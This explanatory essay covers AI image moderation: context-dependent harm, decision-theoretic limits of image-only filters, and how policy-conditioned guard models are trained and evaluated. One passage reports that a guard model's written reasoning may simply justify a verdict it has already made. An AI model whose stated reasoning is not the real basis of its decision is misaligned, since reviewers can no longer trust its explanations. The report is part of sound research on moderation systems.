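### From uploads to generators

Real war footage can be evidence, which generated footage can only imitate. In June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video that falsely showed extensive damage to buildings in Haifa. Meta left it up, but the Oversight Board overturned that decision in March 2026 and found that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label, according to The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war* (2026).

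A filter for graphic violence could easily get both this video and the one from Al-Shifa wrong. It might pass the fake, because damaged buildings can be shown without blood or bodies, and it would probably block the real footage. The real footage needs a warning screen because it is disturbing, while the fake needs an AI label so that viewers know the events may not have happened. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) calls for separate rules for AI-generated content, better detection tools and more information about where media come from.

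A generator should not simply copy a platform's exception for news. The more a generated picture of a current war looks like a photograph, the more easily it can deceive people. People still have good reasons to generate pictures of war, such as for a novel, a film or a history lesson, but these uses don't require anyone to mistake the picture for a photograph. A developer could allow drawings and clearly historical scenes while restricting realistic pictures of current events.

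Medical pictures are different because much of their value comes from being accurate. An anatomical drawing can teach a student where the lymph nodes are whether a person or a model drew it. A generated picture of a breast-cancer symptom could serve the same purpose as the photographs in the Brazilian post, without a patient having to agree to appear in it. It could also mislead patients if it showed the symptom wrongly, and a nudity filter would not detect that error. A generated "photograph" presented as proof that a treatment worked is fake evidence, just as fake war footage is. In both subjects, the risk depends on whether the picture's value comes from showing something that really happened.

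Some reasons for restricting uploads are also weaker for generators. Facebook gave two reasons for its nudity rule: some people may be sensitive to such pictures, and the rule helps prevent people from sharing non-consensual or underage material. Someone who asks a generator for an anatomical picture has chosen to see it, so the first reason matters much less until they share the picture. The second still applies, particularly when a user uploads a photograph of a real person for editing.

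Mistakes by platforms and image generators also have different consequences. If a platform removes the only video of an attack, the public may lose evidence. A teacher who can't get a generator to draw a wound can look for an existing picture, although this takes time and a suitable one may not exist.

Generators have an advantage because the prompt can provide the kind of context that a caption gives an upload. This context can change the verdict considerably. The three vision-language models in *OVERT* judged pictures made from harmful prompts. When they were given both the picture and the prompt, 19.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's responses counted as safe, including refusals. Without the prompt, the figure rose to 70.7%. Part of the difference may come from the prompt leading the models to identify things that the generator had failed to draw.

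### What developers' rules allow

Developers' rules have often been more permissive for medical content than for news, but not consistently. OpenAI's moderation service makes an exception for sex education but not for news, while the company's 2022 policy for DALL·E restricted content about both health and politics. A journalist or medical illustrator can't tell from Google's category names for Imagen which uses are acceptable. Adjustable filters like those from Black Forest Labs could help a medical publisher whose work the default settings block.

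Similar questions arise in education. Cheng and colleagues treated classroom use of copyrighted characters as harmless, but noted that some developers might still refuse it to prevent misuse. They also showed that their method could produce test prompts for stricter rules, such as one that counts crime in video games as unsafe. Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the policy, so a hospital and a children's game company would need different tests.

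Meta's experience shows that a written exception is not enough if classifiers or reviewers cannot apply it. The rule included the breast-cancer exception, but the classifier could not apply it. The awareness exception for graphic videos was in the policy's introduction, so reviewers following the rule could not use it. A generator that refuses within seconds, with no staff to consider the case, would need the exception in the instructions its filter follows.

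The filter would also have to decide how far to trust the user, since anyone can claim to be a doctor or a reporter. Believing a false claim does little harm if the result is a textbook anatomical diagram, but it could do great harm if the result is a realistic picture of a massacre that never happened.

In its September 2026 decision, the Oversight Board suggested that more advanced AI models may be better at recognising when people share graphic material to raise awareness. It also wanted Meta to collect data on whether this is true, publish the results and accept independent oversight.

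## Can harm be judged from the image alone?

Meta restored the videos of dead Iranian protesters because people had posted them to raise awareness. Someone else could post the same footage to celebrate the deaths, and a filter that examined only the footage would have to treat both posts the same way.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolicyShiftGuard* that whether any picture is acceptable depends on which policy applies. They paired each of 265 pictures with several policies, and 262 were acceptable under one policy and prohibited under another. For example, a medical education policy might allow nudity in a teaching context, while a strict family policy blocks it everywhere. The researchers chose pictures near the policies' boundaries, so most pictures online are probably much less open to dispute.

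Whether other AI output is harmful also depends on context. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) note in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that a writing assistant for a fantasy game should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten.

### What a picture leaves out

A sexual photograph of two adults looks the same whether or not they agreed to its publication, but consent matters a great deal to the people shown. When asked about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, the 315 US participants in *Violation of my body* (2024) strongly opposed anyone making one without their consent. In a survey cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

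A filter may detect a face but have no way to tell whether it belongs to a real person. It can estimate someone's age from their appearance but can't confirm it. A service that allows adult nudity therefore needs evidence of age and consent from outside the picture.

An image also doesn't show who will see it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) gives a bridge, a rejection letter and a bottle of pills as examples of pictures that look neutral but could be risky for a vulnerable viewer. A travel site has no reason to block pictures of bridges, but a support service for people in crisis might avoid showing them.

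Purpose and captions can also change what a picture means. *PRJ* (2025), which proposes a context-aware way to judge generated images, notes that a red armband may be harmless in one setting and toxic in another because of its historical or political associations. In *Do You See What I See?* (2021), Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó describe a photograph of baked goods that could be an advertisement for illegal drugs. Facebook built a system that analyses a post's text and pictures together, partly to catch such sales.

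A picture also can't prove that what it shows is true. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied generated pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as fabricated records and posters with dangerous medical advice. Five safety classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of 500 such pictures when given only the image. One of them, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% from the image alone and 43.0% when also given the prompt.

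Much of the harm was nevertheless visible in the pictures. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 check separately for harmful content, its substance and how the picture supported it, the model caught 90.8% from the image alone and wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless controls. So the classifiers' poor results came largely from how they assessed the pictures and only partly from missing context. But a genuine record and a perfect imitation look identical, so analysing the pixels can't tell them apart.

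Context helps only if a system acts on it. The prompts in *FVH-Bench* specified a harmful objective, but the 11 generators tested refused an average of only 2.45% of them.

Whether an image is legal depends on the jurisdiction and sometimes on how the image was made. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) reports that US courts have largely upheld laws against knowingly disclosing intimate images without consent. It argues that the reasons for these laws do not readily extend to AI-generated images, which reveal no private material obtained from the person. A photograph and a generated image that look the same could therefore differ in legal status.

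### The least a filter can get wrong

Suppose a filter recognises everything in a picture correctly but knows nothing about the setting. Let q be the share of the settings where the picture appears in which it violates the rules. The filter has to give the same verdict in all of them. If it blocks the picture, it is wrong in a share 1 − q of the settings, and if it allows the picture, it is wrong in a share q. Its error rate for that picture is therefore at least

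min(q, 1 − q)

A filter can't do better by choosing at random whether to block the picture. If it blocks with probability b, its error rate is b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q, which always lies between q and 1 − q. Better recognition doesn't help either, because the calculation already assumes perfect recognition.

The lowest possible error rate for a whole service is the average of min(q, 1 − q) over all its pictures, weighted by how often each appears. This can be small. If 95% of appearances are of pictures that are acceptable everywhere or prohibited everywhere, and the rest are of pictures with q = 0.2, the minimum is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. Some filters in the CERTH study missed most hateful pictures, so they have more basic problems than missing context.

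The two kinds of error may also have different costs. Let C_block be the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable picture and C_miss the cost of letting a violating one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_block, and allowing has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

q > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

A photograph of open surgery might be acceptable in 80% of the settings where it appears, such as medical courses and hospital websites, and prohibited in the other 20%, such as children's games. If allowing a prohibited image is five times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, a filter that sees only the image should block any picture that is prohibited in more than one-sixth of its settings, or about 17%. Counting a wrongful block as one unit of harm, blocking the surgical photograph causes 0.8 units on average and allowing it causes 1.0. The filter should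 therefore block the photograph, even though this is the wrong decision in 80% of the settings.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a wrongful block | Block when q exceeds | Best verdict at q = 0.2 | Settings where that verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | Allow | 20% |
| 3 times | 0.25 | Allow | 20% |
| 5 times | 0.17 | Block | 80% |
| 20 times | 0.05 | Block | 80% |

When the filter refuses to give a medical student the photograph, it is doing what its operator should want, given its input. Adjusting the threshold would only make things worse for the operator. With reliable information about the setting, however, the filter could allow the photograph in the course and block it in the game. That would save the whole 0.8 per picture, so the information is worth up to that much to the operator.

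### What the calculation assumes

The operator needs to know q, the share of settings in which an image violates the rules. An estimate may be rough, and near the threshold a small error can change whether the filter should block the image. If the surgical photograph violated the rules in 15% of settings instead of 20%, the filter should allow it.

The value of q also depends on which settings the filter serves. A hospital's teaching site is close to a single setting, so q is near 0 or 1 for most pictures there, and a simple image classifier adjusted for that site may work well. Judging harm from the image alone is much harder for a filter that serves many different customers, or for a general-purpose image generator whose users could be doing almost anything.

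Each setting must also have a rule that gives a definite answer. Leibo and colleagues observe that some norms are implicit, meaning people recognise breaches but can't state the rule precisely. Annotators disagree about hate and stereotypes even with written instructions. If people can't agree on whether a picture breaks a setting's rules, q has no single correct value. The calculation also treats every miss as equally harmful, although a surgical photograph might do more harm in a game for young children than on a cooking site.

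Finally, the filter can only block or allow an image, while real services can also add a warning or ask a person to review it. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that labels videos automatically only when its score is very high or very low, and sends the rest to human annotators. Its labels help train other moderation models and don't directly remove videos, but a filter could also send uncertain images to people.

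Suppose a human review always gives the right answer and adds a loss of 0.2 on the scale above. Review then has a lower expected loss than allowing the picture when 5q > 0.2, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when 1 − q > 0.2. It is therefore the best choice when q is between 0.04 and 0.8, as it is for the surgical photograph. But the reviewer must be able to find out where the picture will appear, because a person who sees only the picture faces the same minimum error as the filter.

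Appeals are another way to supply missing information. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs appeals and deliberation because meaning depends on context, time and intention.

### Harmless pictures that are harmful together

An image's context can include other images. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui et al., 2026) gives the example of separate pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each is unremarkable alone, but together they suggest a suicide by overdose.

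The researchers collected 1,434 harmful sets of this kind in seven categories, including self-harm, hate, regulated goods and financial crime. For most of them, language models wrote a harmful scenario and split it into visual clues, and image generators drew each clue as a separate, harmless picture. Three large models then checked the sets, but the models often disagreed, so two human annotators also reviewed each set. The researchers added an equal number of harmless sets and reserved 574 of the combined sets, half of them harmful, for testing.

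For the results in the table, commercial moderation services received each set of pictures merged into one, because they accept only single images. The other systems received the pictures separately.

| System | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 16.4% | 3.5% | 56.5% |
| Baidu | 22.0% | 3.5% | 59.2% |
| Alibaba | 10.5% | 4.9% | 52.8% |
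| Tencent | 30.0% | 16.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 0.7% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0% | 9.8% | 91.1% |

The commercial services and Llama Guard 4 did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Merging the pictures explains part of this. When GPT-5.4 also received merged pictures, the share of harmful sets it caught fell from 75.6% to 58.5%, which is still more than three times the share that OpenAI's moderation service caught under the same conditions.

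Lv and colleagues trained their own model, MiShield-8B, on other sets from the same collection, which probably gave it an advantage. They also acknowledge that artificial sets may not resemble what people post on social media. In a separate check of 200 test sets, human annotators agreed with the model's verdict on 88.0%.

These results strengthen the argument from context in one respect. A filter that checks pictures one at a time can classify every picture correctly and still let a harmful set through. To stop the set, it would have to block pictures of pills or medicine bottles wherever they appear. A generator's output filter has this problem if a user requests the pictures separately, unless the filter also checks what the user made earlier.

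More context can also cause new errors. GPT-5.4 interpreted pictures of tickets or collectibles, cash and handwritten records as an illegal deal, although they were consistent with an exchange between hobbyists. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more harmful sets than the other general-purpose models but wrongly flagged nearly a third of the harmless ones. MiShield also flagged harmless sets and sometimes missed harmful ones, as when it mistook pills and a digital scale for confectionery packaging.

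Even a complete set of pictures is not always enough to judge harm. The three pictures that suggest an overdose could appear in a suicide-prevention campaign, so the filter would also need information about who was publishing them and why.

### Reasons to ignore the setting

For some imagery, context makes no difference. Sexual imagery of children is the clearest case, because no caption, audience or stated purpose makes it acceptable. Asking about the user's purpose would only give them a chance to make excuses. In the formula, q is 1 and the minimum error is zero. Shenkman and colleagues describe how services find known images of this kind by comparing compact digital fingerprints with databases of earlier material.

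Shenkman and colleagues also consider automated tools better suited to plain features, such as clear nudity or blood, than to judgments that depend on context. Song and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Three vision-language models made 475,569 judgments about what 8,973 pictures showed, and all three agreed on 97.5% of them. Agreement doesn't prove the models were right, and many of the judgments were probably easy, such as finding no weapon in a picture without one. Still, describing a picture appears to be much easier than deciding whether to allow it, so a service can automate the description and leave the decision to a rule written for its own setting.

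A simple rule is also more predictable. If a site prohibits all nudity, an illustrator knows before starting work that a nude will not be allowed. A rule that depends on the image's purpose gives the filter or the moderator more discretion. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* warns that automated moderation can misread regional dress as a violation, and a vague instruction to consider context could make such biases harder to detect. However, a simple rule also blocks acceptable pictures, including art and medical images. A small site may reasonably accept that, but it is harder to justify for a filter that thousands of businesses share.

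People can also reuse a picture outside the setting it was made for, as when a student copies a surgical picture from a course and posts it where children will see it. The calculation can include this if q covers later uses as well as the first. Suppose 5% of the surgical pictures made for a course end up causing harm elsewhere. The service should still allow them unless each harmful reuse does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongful block (0.95/0.05).

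That condition is probably easy to meet for surgical pictures but not for a realistic fake photograph of a current war or a sexual picture of a real person. The respondents in *Violation of my body* objected to people making sexual images of them, and objected even more to people sharing those images. A private setting is therefore a weak reason to allow a picture whose main harm would come from its spread.

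### Stated purposes and vouched settings

Users can lie about their purpose. Saying that a surgical picture is "for a medical class" is evidence of an acceptable use only if people with unacceptable uses are less likely to say it.

Return to the photograph with q = 0.2, and suppose that everyone with an acceptable purpose says it is for a class. If a share f of the people with unacceptable purposes make the same claim, the share of violations among all requests with the claim is

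0.2f / (0.2f + 0.8)

If half of them lie, this comes to about 0.11, which is below the threshold of 0.17, so the filter should allow the request. If 90% lie, it is about 0.18, and the filter should block the request. The decision changes at f = 0.8. Once people learn that mentioning a class works, f is likely to rise towards 1. The claim then carries no information, and honest students lose out because the filter can no longer distinguish them from everyone else.

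The company that operates a medical teaching service, by contrast, can restrict accounts to enrolled students, display the pictures only within its courses and keep records of who requested what. It can also sign a contract with the generator's developer and lose access if it breaks the terms. The developer then has to check one business instead of judging millions of individual claims, and a student can't change the setting by typing a sentence. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic similarly distinguishes between the operators that build products on its interface and the end users of those products.

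Operators can lie too, or do their checks badly. An operator's word deserves more trust than a user's only if the developer verifies it and the operator has something to lose. The developer of a downloadable model may not know who the operators are. Black Forest Labs, for example, does only limited checks on its licensees.

Even an honest operator can't verify all the relevant context. The operator of a teaching service may know its audience, its purpose and the laws where it operates, and can put these facts into a written policy for a guard model. But it needs a consent record to know whether a patient in an uploaded photograph agreed to its use, and a qualified reviewer to check whether a generated wound is medically accurate. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot knows even less, because the next request could come from a surgeon, a novelist or someone who wants to humiliate a former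 partner. The chatbot therefore has to rely more on what the picture shows.

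## How does a guard model apply a written policy?

A policy-conditioned guard receives the operator's rules as text with each picture, so editing the rules can change the verdict without retraining. A conventional image classifier takes only the picture as input and always gives it the same score.

*SingGuard* writes the function more fully as

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

where x is the content to check (a user's request, any images and, if there is one, a chatbot's reply) and P is the list of rules in force. The output y is "safe" or "unsafe", c names the rule that the content breaks, and z is an optional written explanation. Only the rules in P count. The guard should pass a harmful picture that no current rule covers, and it should enforce a rule that the operator added this morning.

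Instead of relying on a vendor's labels, a newspaper using a guard model could write a policy that allows news photographs of a massacre and blocks pictures celebrating one, though the model would still have to tell the two apart.

### One photograph, two policies

A guard model might have to judge a clinical photograph of a woman's bare breast, with a ruler beside a visible symptom of cancer. To train and test their guard, PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues wrote several nudity policies, including one for a strict family service and one for medical education. The table shows some of these policies' rules.

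| Content | Family policy | Medical-education policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed genitals or female nipples | Blocked | Blocked unless the picture is medical or educational |
| Sexually suggestive acts | Blocked | Blocked |
| Swimwear | Blocked | Allowed |
| Diseased skin or internal organs | Blocked | Allowed |

The guard receives the photograph, the policy text and an instruction to answer in a fixed format. A full prompt contains seven policies, one each for nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural sensitivity, privacy, and text inside images. If the photograph complies with the six policies other than nudity, the correct output is `true | 01` under the family policy and `false` under the medical policy. Here "true" means a violation, and 01 is the number of the nudity category.

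Each policy is also written as a short piece of code that determines the correct answer from facts about the picture. The relevant facts here are that the picture shows an exposed nipple and that it is medical. The family rule blocks any picture that shows an exposed nipple. The medical rule blocks such pictures unless they are medical, so it allows this photograph.

The medical exception still depends on what the picture shows. The models that supplied the facts had instructions to rely only on visible evidence, and this photograph qualifies because it looks clinical. A patient's own phone picture of the same symptom might not, even on a hospital's website. An operator who knows that all uploads come from patients should therefore say so in the policy, because the guard may not infer it. The other policies also apply, and violating any one of them is enough to block an image. If the patient's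 face were recognisable, a strict privacy policy would block the photograph even if the nudity policy allowed it.

A written policy can easily contradict itself. Song and colleagues' policy for general social media allows medical and educational content, but it blocks exposed female nipples except in artistic, cultural or sporting contexts. The first clause seems to allow a clinical photograph of a woman's bare breasts that the second seems to block. The code blocks it, so a guard that followed the first clause would get the answer wrong. Meta's policy on graphic videos contained a similar conflict.

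### What an operator can change

The amount of a policy that an operator can rewrite has grown since 2024. The table compares six guards.

| Guard | What the operator can change | What training has fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (2024) | Which categories apply, and the rules within them | Nine categories |
| ShieldGemma 2 (2025) | The policy text and the threshold | Practice on Google's policies for three harms |
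| SafeVision (2025) | Extra categories, and whether to get an explanation | Familiar categories with their own tokens |
| SafeGuard-VL (March 2026) | The whole policy, including its categories | Verdicts learned from LlavaGuard's training pictures |
| SingGuard (June 2026) | Any set of rules, and how much reasoning to write | A default list of more than 80 types of risk |
| PolicyShiftGuard (July 2026) | The policy for each category | Seven categories and the answer format |

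LlavaGuard gives a safety rating, a category and a reason. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an operator can exempt one of LlavaGuard's nine categories or adjust the rules inside it, but can't add a new one. ShieldGemma 2 checks a picture against one policy at a time and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as its score.

An operator can add a category to SafeVision by describing it in the prompt, and a separate language model first rewrites the description in a standard form. The original categories keep an advantage because Xu and colleagues gave each one its own single-token name, which categories added later lack. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. The single-token names and similar changes to the answer format together cut the time per picture by 18.2% and slightly improved accuracy.

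SafeGuard-VL, which Piao and colleagues built, accepts a policy in ordinary language with whatever categories the operator chooses. SingGuard can use its default list, part of it, a narrower or wider version of its rules, or new rules for a subject such as finance or health. But every PolicyShiftGuard prompt follows the same seven-category plan, and its policies are mostly in English and share one structured style. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have not covered policies written like legal documents or long policies written by users.

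In all six guards, training also limits what the model can recognise. A rule against a particular hate symbol has no effect if the model can't identify the symbol.

### Why a model learns to ignore the policy

If every training example contains the same policy text, the text can't help the model predict which pictures are labelled "unsafe". A model that has merely memorised what unsafe pictures look like will do as well as one that applies the policy, so training may produce either one. The difference appears only when an operator changes the policy.

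Varying the policy text isn't enough to teach a model to apply it if the labels rarely change with the text. If 95% of the training pictures have the same label under every policy, a model can ignore the policy and still be right at least 95% of the time.

Piao and colleagues tested this with five policies, from L1, which allowed every test picture, to L5, which prohibited 59% of them. They fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After training on L1, the model labeled every picture safe under all five policies. This is an extreme case, because all the L1 training labels were "safe".

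Training on L4, the second strictest policy, raised the model's F1 on L4 from 0.709 to 0.737 but lowered its F1 on L5 from 0.703 to 0.584. Training on L5 raised F1 on that policy to 0.844 and changed the scores on L2, L3 and L4 by less than four points. The original model had already done almost as poorly on L1 and L2, where Piao and colleagues describe severe drops. Accuracy on L1 fell from 47.5% to 40.7%, which is about eight pictures in a test built from 62 pairs. Fine-tuning on one policy can therefore make a model worse at applying others, but it didn't always do so in this test.

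Narrow fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability to follow instructions. QwenGuard is a version of LlavaGuard built on a Qwen model. When Piao and colleagues showed it an image of a street and asked a multiple-choice question about the number of incoming cars, it wrote a safety assessment instead of choosing an answer. It averaged 36.0% on four general tests of visual understanding, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL.

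Xu and colleagues blame such problems partly on training sets with only one question and answer per picture. They think a model trained this way quickly overfits to the moderation task and becomes worse at understanding pictures and following policies. For SafeVision, they wrote six questions and answers per picture, which gave the model practice in analysing harmful content, following a policy and naming the category with different amounts of guidance.

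They also cleaned the training set in each training round by having SafeVision and three other vision-language models vote on whether each picture belonged in its category. SafeVision's vote had a weight of w√e, where w is the starting weight and e is the round number, and the other three models shared the rest equally. With w = 0.25, SafeVision would have a quarter of the vote in the first round and half in the fourth. Increasing its weight makes sense if SafeVision is improving, but it also makes SafeVision's mistakes more likely to remove correctly labeled pictures.

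### Describing before judging

SafeGuard-VL learns to describe unsafe images before it learns to judge them. The first stage of training uses about 100,000 pictures from the internet that contain unsafe material. Qwen2.5-VL writes a caption for each, but it tends to leave out or soften the sensitive parts. It might, for example, describe the clinical photograph as "a person at a medical appointment". A model that never mentions the bare breast has little basis for applying a rule about nudity, so a more permissive model, Gemma 27B, restores the missing details. Qwen2.5-VL then trains on the corrected captions.

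Correcting the captions raised the first stage's F1 on *UnsafeBench* from 0.532 to 0.670, and the second stage of training raised it to 0.722. These figures show better detection under a single policy, so they aren't evidence that the model adapts to new ones.

The correction step may also remove context that a guard needs. Piao and colleagues say that Gemma must only add unsafe details and leave the neutral parts of the caption alone, but in their published instructions they tell it to delete descriptions unrelated to the harm, such as scenery and neutral objects. Those could easily include the examination room or the ruler in a clinical photograph, which are the evidence for a medical exception.

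The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model gets a picture and a policy and writes several answers. Training rewards the answers with the correct verdict, which makes the model more likely to give them. Piao and colleagues took the pictures and labels for this stage from LlavaGuard's training set.

They argue that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's abilities because it adjusts the probabilities of the model's own answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy text that someone else wrote. In one comparison that supports this, a version of SafeGuard-VL that skipped the first stage and used the same data as QwenGuard averaged 57.0% on the general tests, about the same as the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL.

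Reinforcement learning also improved the model less on L5, the policy used for training. F1 on that policy rose only from 0.703 to 0.729, compared with 0.844 after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may have done less damage elsewhere partly because it changed the model less.

Reinforcement learning alone didn't improve adaptation, either. The version trained only that way averaged 0.456 over the five policies, slightly below the original model's 0.487. Piao and colleagues raised the score to 0.494 by training the model on pairs of pictures that taught it which detail mattered. They made each pair by editing the violating part out of an unsafe picture.

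### The same picture under two policies

PolicyShiftGuard is also trained on pairs, but each pair has the same picture with two different policies. The model comes in two sizes, built on versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

In the first stage, the model trains on 3,000 examples, half of them violations. Song and colleagues shuffle the order of the seven policies, their identifiers and the number of each category, and change the correct answer to match, so the model has to find the number in the prompt. If nudity is category 05 in one prompt and 02 in another, a model that has memorised "nude picture, answer 01" will be wrong both times.

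Shuffling raised the larger model's average F1 across training policies and new ones from 0.657 to 0.729. But a model could still block every nude and do no more than look up the right number. Song and colleagues also measured how often a model judged the same picture correctly under both a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. For new policies, this score was 9.7 points lower with shuffling.

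*SingGuard*'s training data vary the content of the policy as well as its presentation. The same picture may appear with the full list of rules, a few of them, or a single rule unrelated to the picture. In the last case, the correct answer is "safe", even if the default list would prohibit the picture. The developers also add exceptions to rules or widen their scope, then relabel the examples. Language models write new rules, and other models check that each rule is general enough and leads to the intended verdict.

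Song and colleagues' second stage consists of 1,908 matched pairs. Each contains one picture, a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it, so a model that ignores the policy gets exactly half the answers right. Some of the policies appear only in this stage, including one for a dating app and one for a museum's digital archive. The dating app's policy allows a photograph of someone in a bikini, while the museum's prohibits it.

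A special term in the training objective compares the two halves of each pair:

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the picture with the blocking policy, q⁻ is the same picture with the allowing policy, and s is the model's score for the answer "true" (a violation). The margin m is the smallest gap between the scores that avoids a penalty.

Suppose the margin m is 1 and the model gives the clinical photograph a score of 2.0 under the family policy and 1.7 under the medical policy. The gap is 0.3, so the loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Training reduces the loss by raising the first score and lowering the second until they are at least 1 apart. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always the full margin.

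A wide gap doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. If the model blocks any picture with a score above zero, scores of 2.4 and 1.2 satisfy the margin but still block the photograph under both policies. The full objective therefore has four terms:

L = L_CE + λ_l L_label + λ_p L_pair + λ_w L_cat

L_CE rewards the exact answer, L_label separates the correct verdict from the wrong one for each prompt, and L_cat helps the model name the right category. The λ values weight the last three terms.

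Removing the pair term reduced the larger model's average F1 from 0.769 to 0.592. The model had scored 0.729 before the second stage, so training on the same pairs without the comparison made it worse. This is surprising, because the ordinary terms also penalise a model that gives both prompts the same answer. The smaller model showed the same pattern. Song and colleagues evaluated their finished models repeatedly but did not report repeating the training, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

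After the second stage, the larger model's score for getting both verdicts right rose from 57.5% to 70.4% on pairs of new policies, but fell from 83.1% to 73.8% on policies from the first stage. An operator whose rules closely resemble those in the training set might do better with the first-stage model.

### Short verdicts and written reasoning

A guard model can give only a verdict or write out its reasoning first. PolicyShiftGuard usually finishes within five tokens, and the first token is enough to decide whether to block. The larger model takes about 0.16 seconds per image. Writing out the reasoning takes far longer, as the table shows for three models that can do both.

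| Model | Short verdict | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.09 s | 20.3 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.12 s | 13.1 s |
| SingGuard | 0.43 s | 7.28 s |

The SingGuard times come from a different study, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. At OpenAI's reported volume of 4 billion pictures a week, a guard that took 7.28 seconds per picture would have to check about 48,000 pictures at once. At 0.43 seconds per picture, it would have to check about 2,800.

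Results differ on whether the extra time spent reasoning improves the verdicts. When Song and colleagues trained the larger PolicyShiftGuard to write its reasoning, its average F1 after the first stage was 0.640, compared with 0.729 for short verdicts on the same pictures and labels. But reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had no special training as a guard, from 60.2% to 67.2%. SingGuard's accuracy on a test in which the rules change was also higher with full reasoning, at 74.2%, than with short verdicts, at 72.0%.

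Differences in training could explain this. PolicyShiftGuard learned from 3,000 examples of reasoning, each written by a language model that already knew the correct answer. SingGuard learned from more than a million, written by language models that had to go through the rules one at a time and mark each as broken, not broken or not applicable. The developers discarded an example if its answer still didn't match the correct label after a second attempt.

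A verdict is also easier to check when the guard goes through the rules. If it blocks the clinical photograph, a reviewer can see whether it failed to recognise the medical setting or overlooked the exception. But the written reasons may not be the cause of the verdict. SingGuard's format begins with a quick verdict, and its developers found that the reasoning that followed could simply justify that verdict.

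They tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the final answer:

R = 0.8 × R_binary + 0.2 × R_category

R_binary rewards the right verdict, and R_category rewards naming the right rule. The quick verdict in the first word does not directly affect the update. A response that starts with "unsafe", works through the medical exception and ends with "safe" can therefore earn the full reward.

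SingGuard's hybrid mode writes out its reasoning only when the quick verdict is uncertain. It measures confidence by comparing the probabilities of the two possible first words:

confidence = p(chosen verdict) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)]

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.18, its confidence in "unsafe" is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8. It would continue to the reasoning if the cut-off were 0.9, but would stop at the "unsafe" answer if the cut-off were 0.75.

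The hybrid mode took 0.67 seconds on average and was 73.8% accurate on the test with changing rules, so it kept most of the benefit of full reasoning. The times imply that only about 4% to 9% of the examples needed written reasoning, depending on how long the quick step takes by itself. The share could be higher for a service that changes its rules often.

This mode can fail when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If its default list prohibits nudity, it may confidently classify a bare breast as unsafe and stop before it reaches the operator's medical exception. *SingGuard* acknowledges that the confidence scores may be unreliable for content unlike the training data. An operator with unusual rules could raise the confidence cut-off or use full reasoning until tests on its own pictures show that the quick verdicts are reliable.

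### Splitting a policy into questions

Another way to apply a policy is to turn it into factual yes-or-no questions. Song and colleagues had three labelling models answer 53 such questions about each picture, including whether it showed swimwear or a medical setting. The code for each policy then turned the majority answers into a verdict.

A service could use the same procedure in place of a trained guard. If the museum decided to allow swimwear, its staff could delete one condition from the code. The change would take effect at once and leave the rest of the policy as it was, which training cannot guarantee. However, the procedure can only check what its list of questions covers. A museum that wanted to block photographs of stolen objects would need a new question, and probably information from outside the picture.

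Asking 53 questions is also much slower than producing a five-token verdict. Each extra question adds a chance of a false positive, just as each extra section does when a picture is checked in sections. The family policy blocks a picture if the answer to any of eight questions is yes, so one wrong yes is enough to block it.

Meta's CLUE reduces the work by making only the checks it needs. It uses a general vision-language model without training on human labels. It first rewrites vague rules in more objective terms and skips those irrelevant to the picture. It then splits each remaining rule into conditions that must all hold for a violation. For the medical policy, these could be that the picture shows a bare breast, that the nipple is visible and that there is no medical context. If any condition is not met, the picture doesn't violate the rule. If the model's quick answers are inconclusive,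 it writes out its reasoning, much as SingGuard does in its hybrid mode. VMODA, the moderation system from Bao, Wang and colleagues, also aims to work with different sets of rules.

Some rules are hard to reduce to factual questions. One policy in Piao and colleagues' test, for example, prohibits content that "aesthetically glorifies sadness". Even Song and colleagues' list includes the question of whether a picture is a recognised work of art, usually one with aesthetic or historical value. Three models can vote on the answer, and the code will apply it consistently, but a photographer whose nude was rejected could still reasonably object.

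## Do guard models follow the policy they are given?

Most image safety tests give each picture a single label, so they can't show whether a guard changes its verdict when the policy changes.

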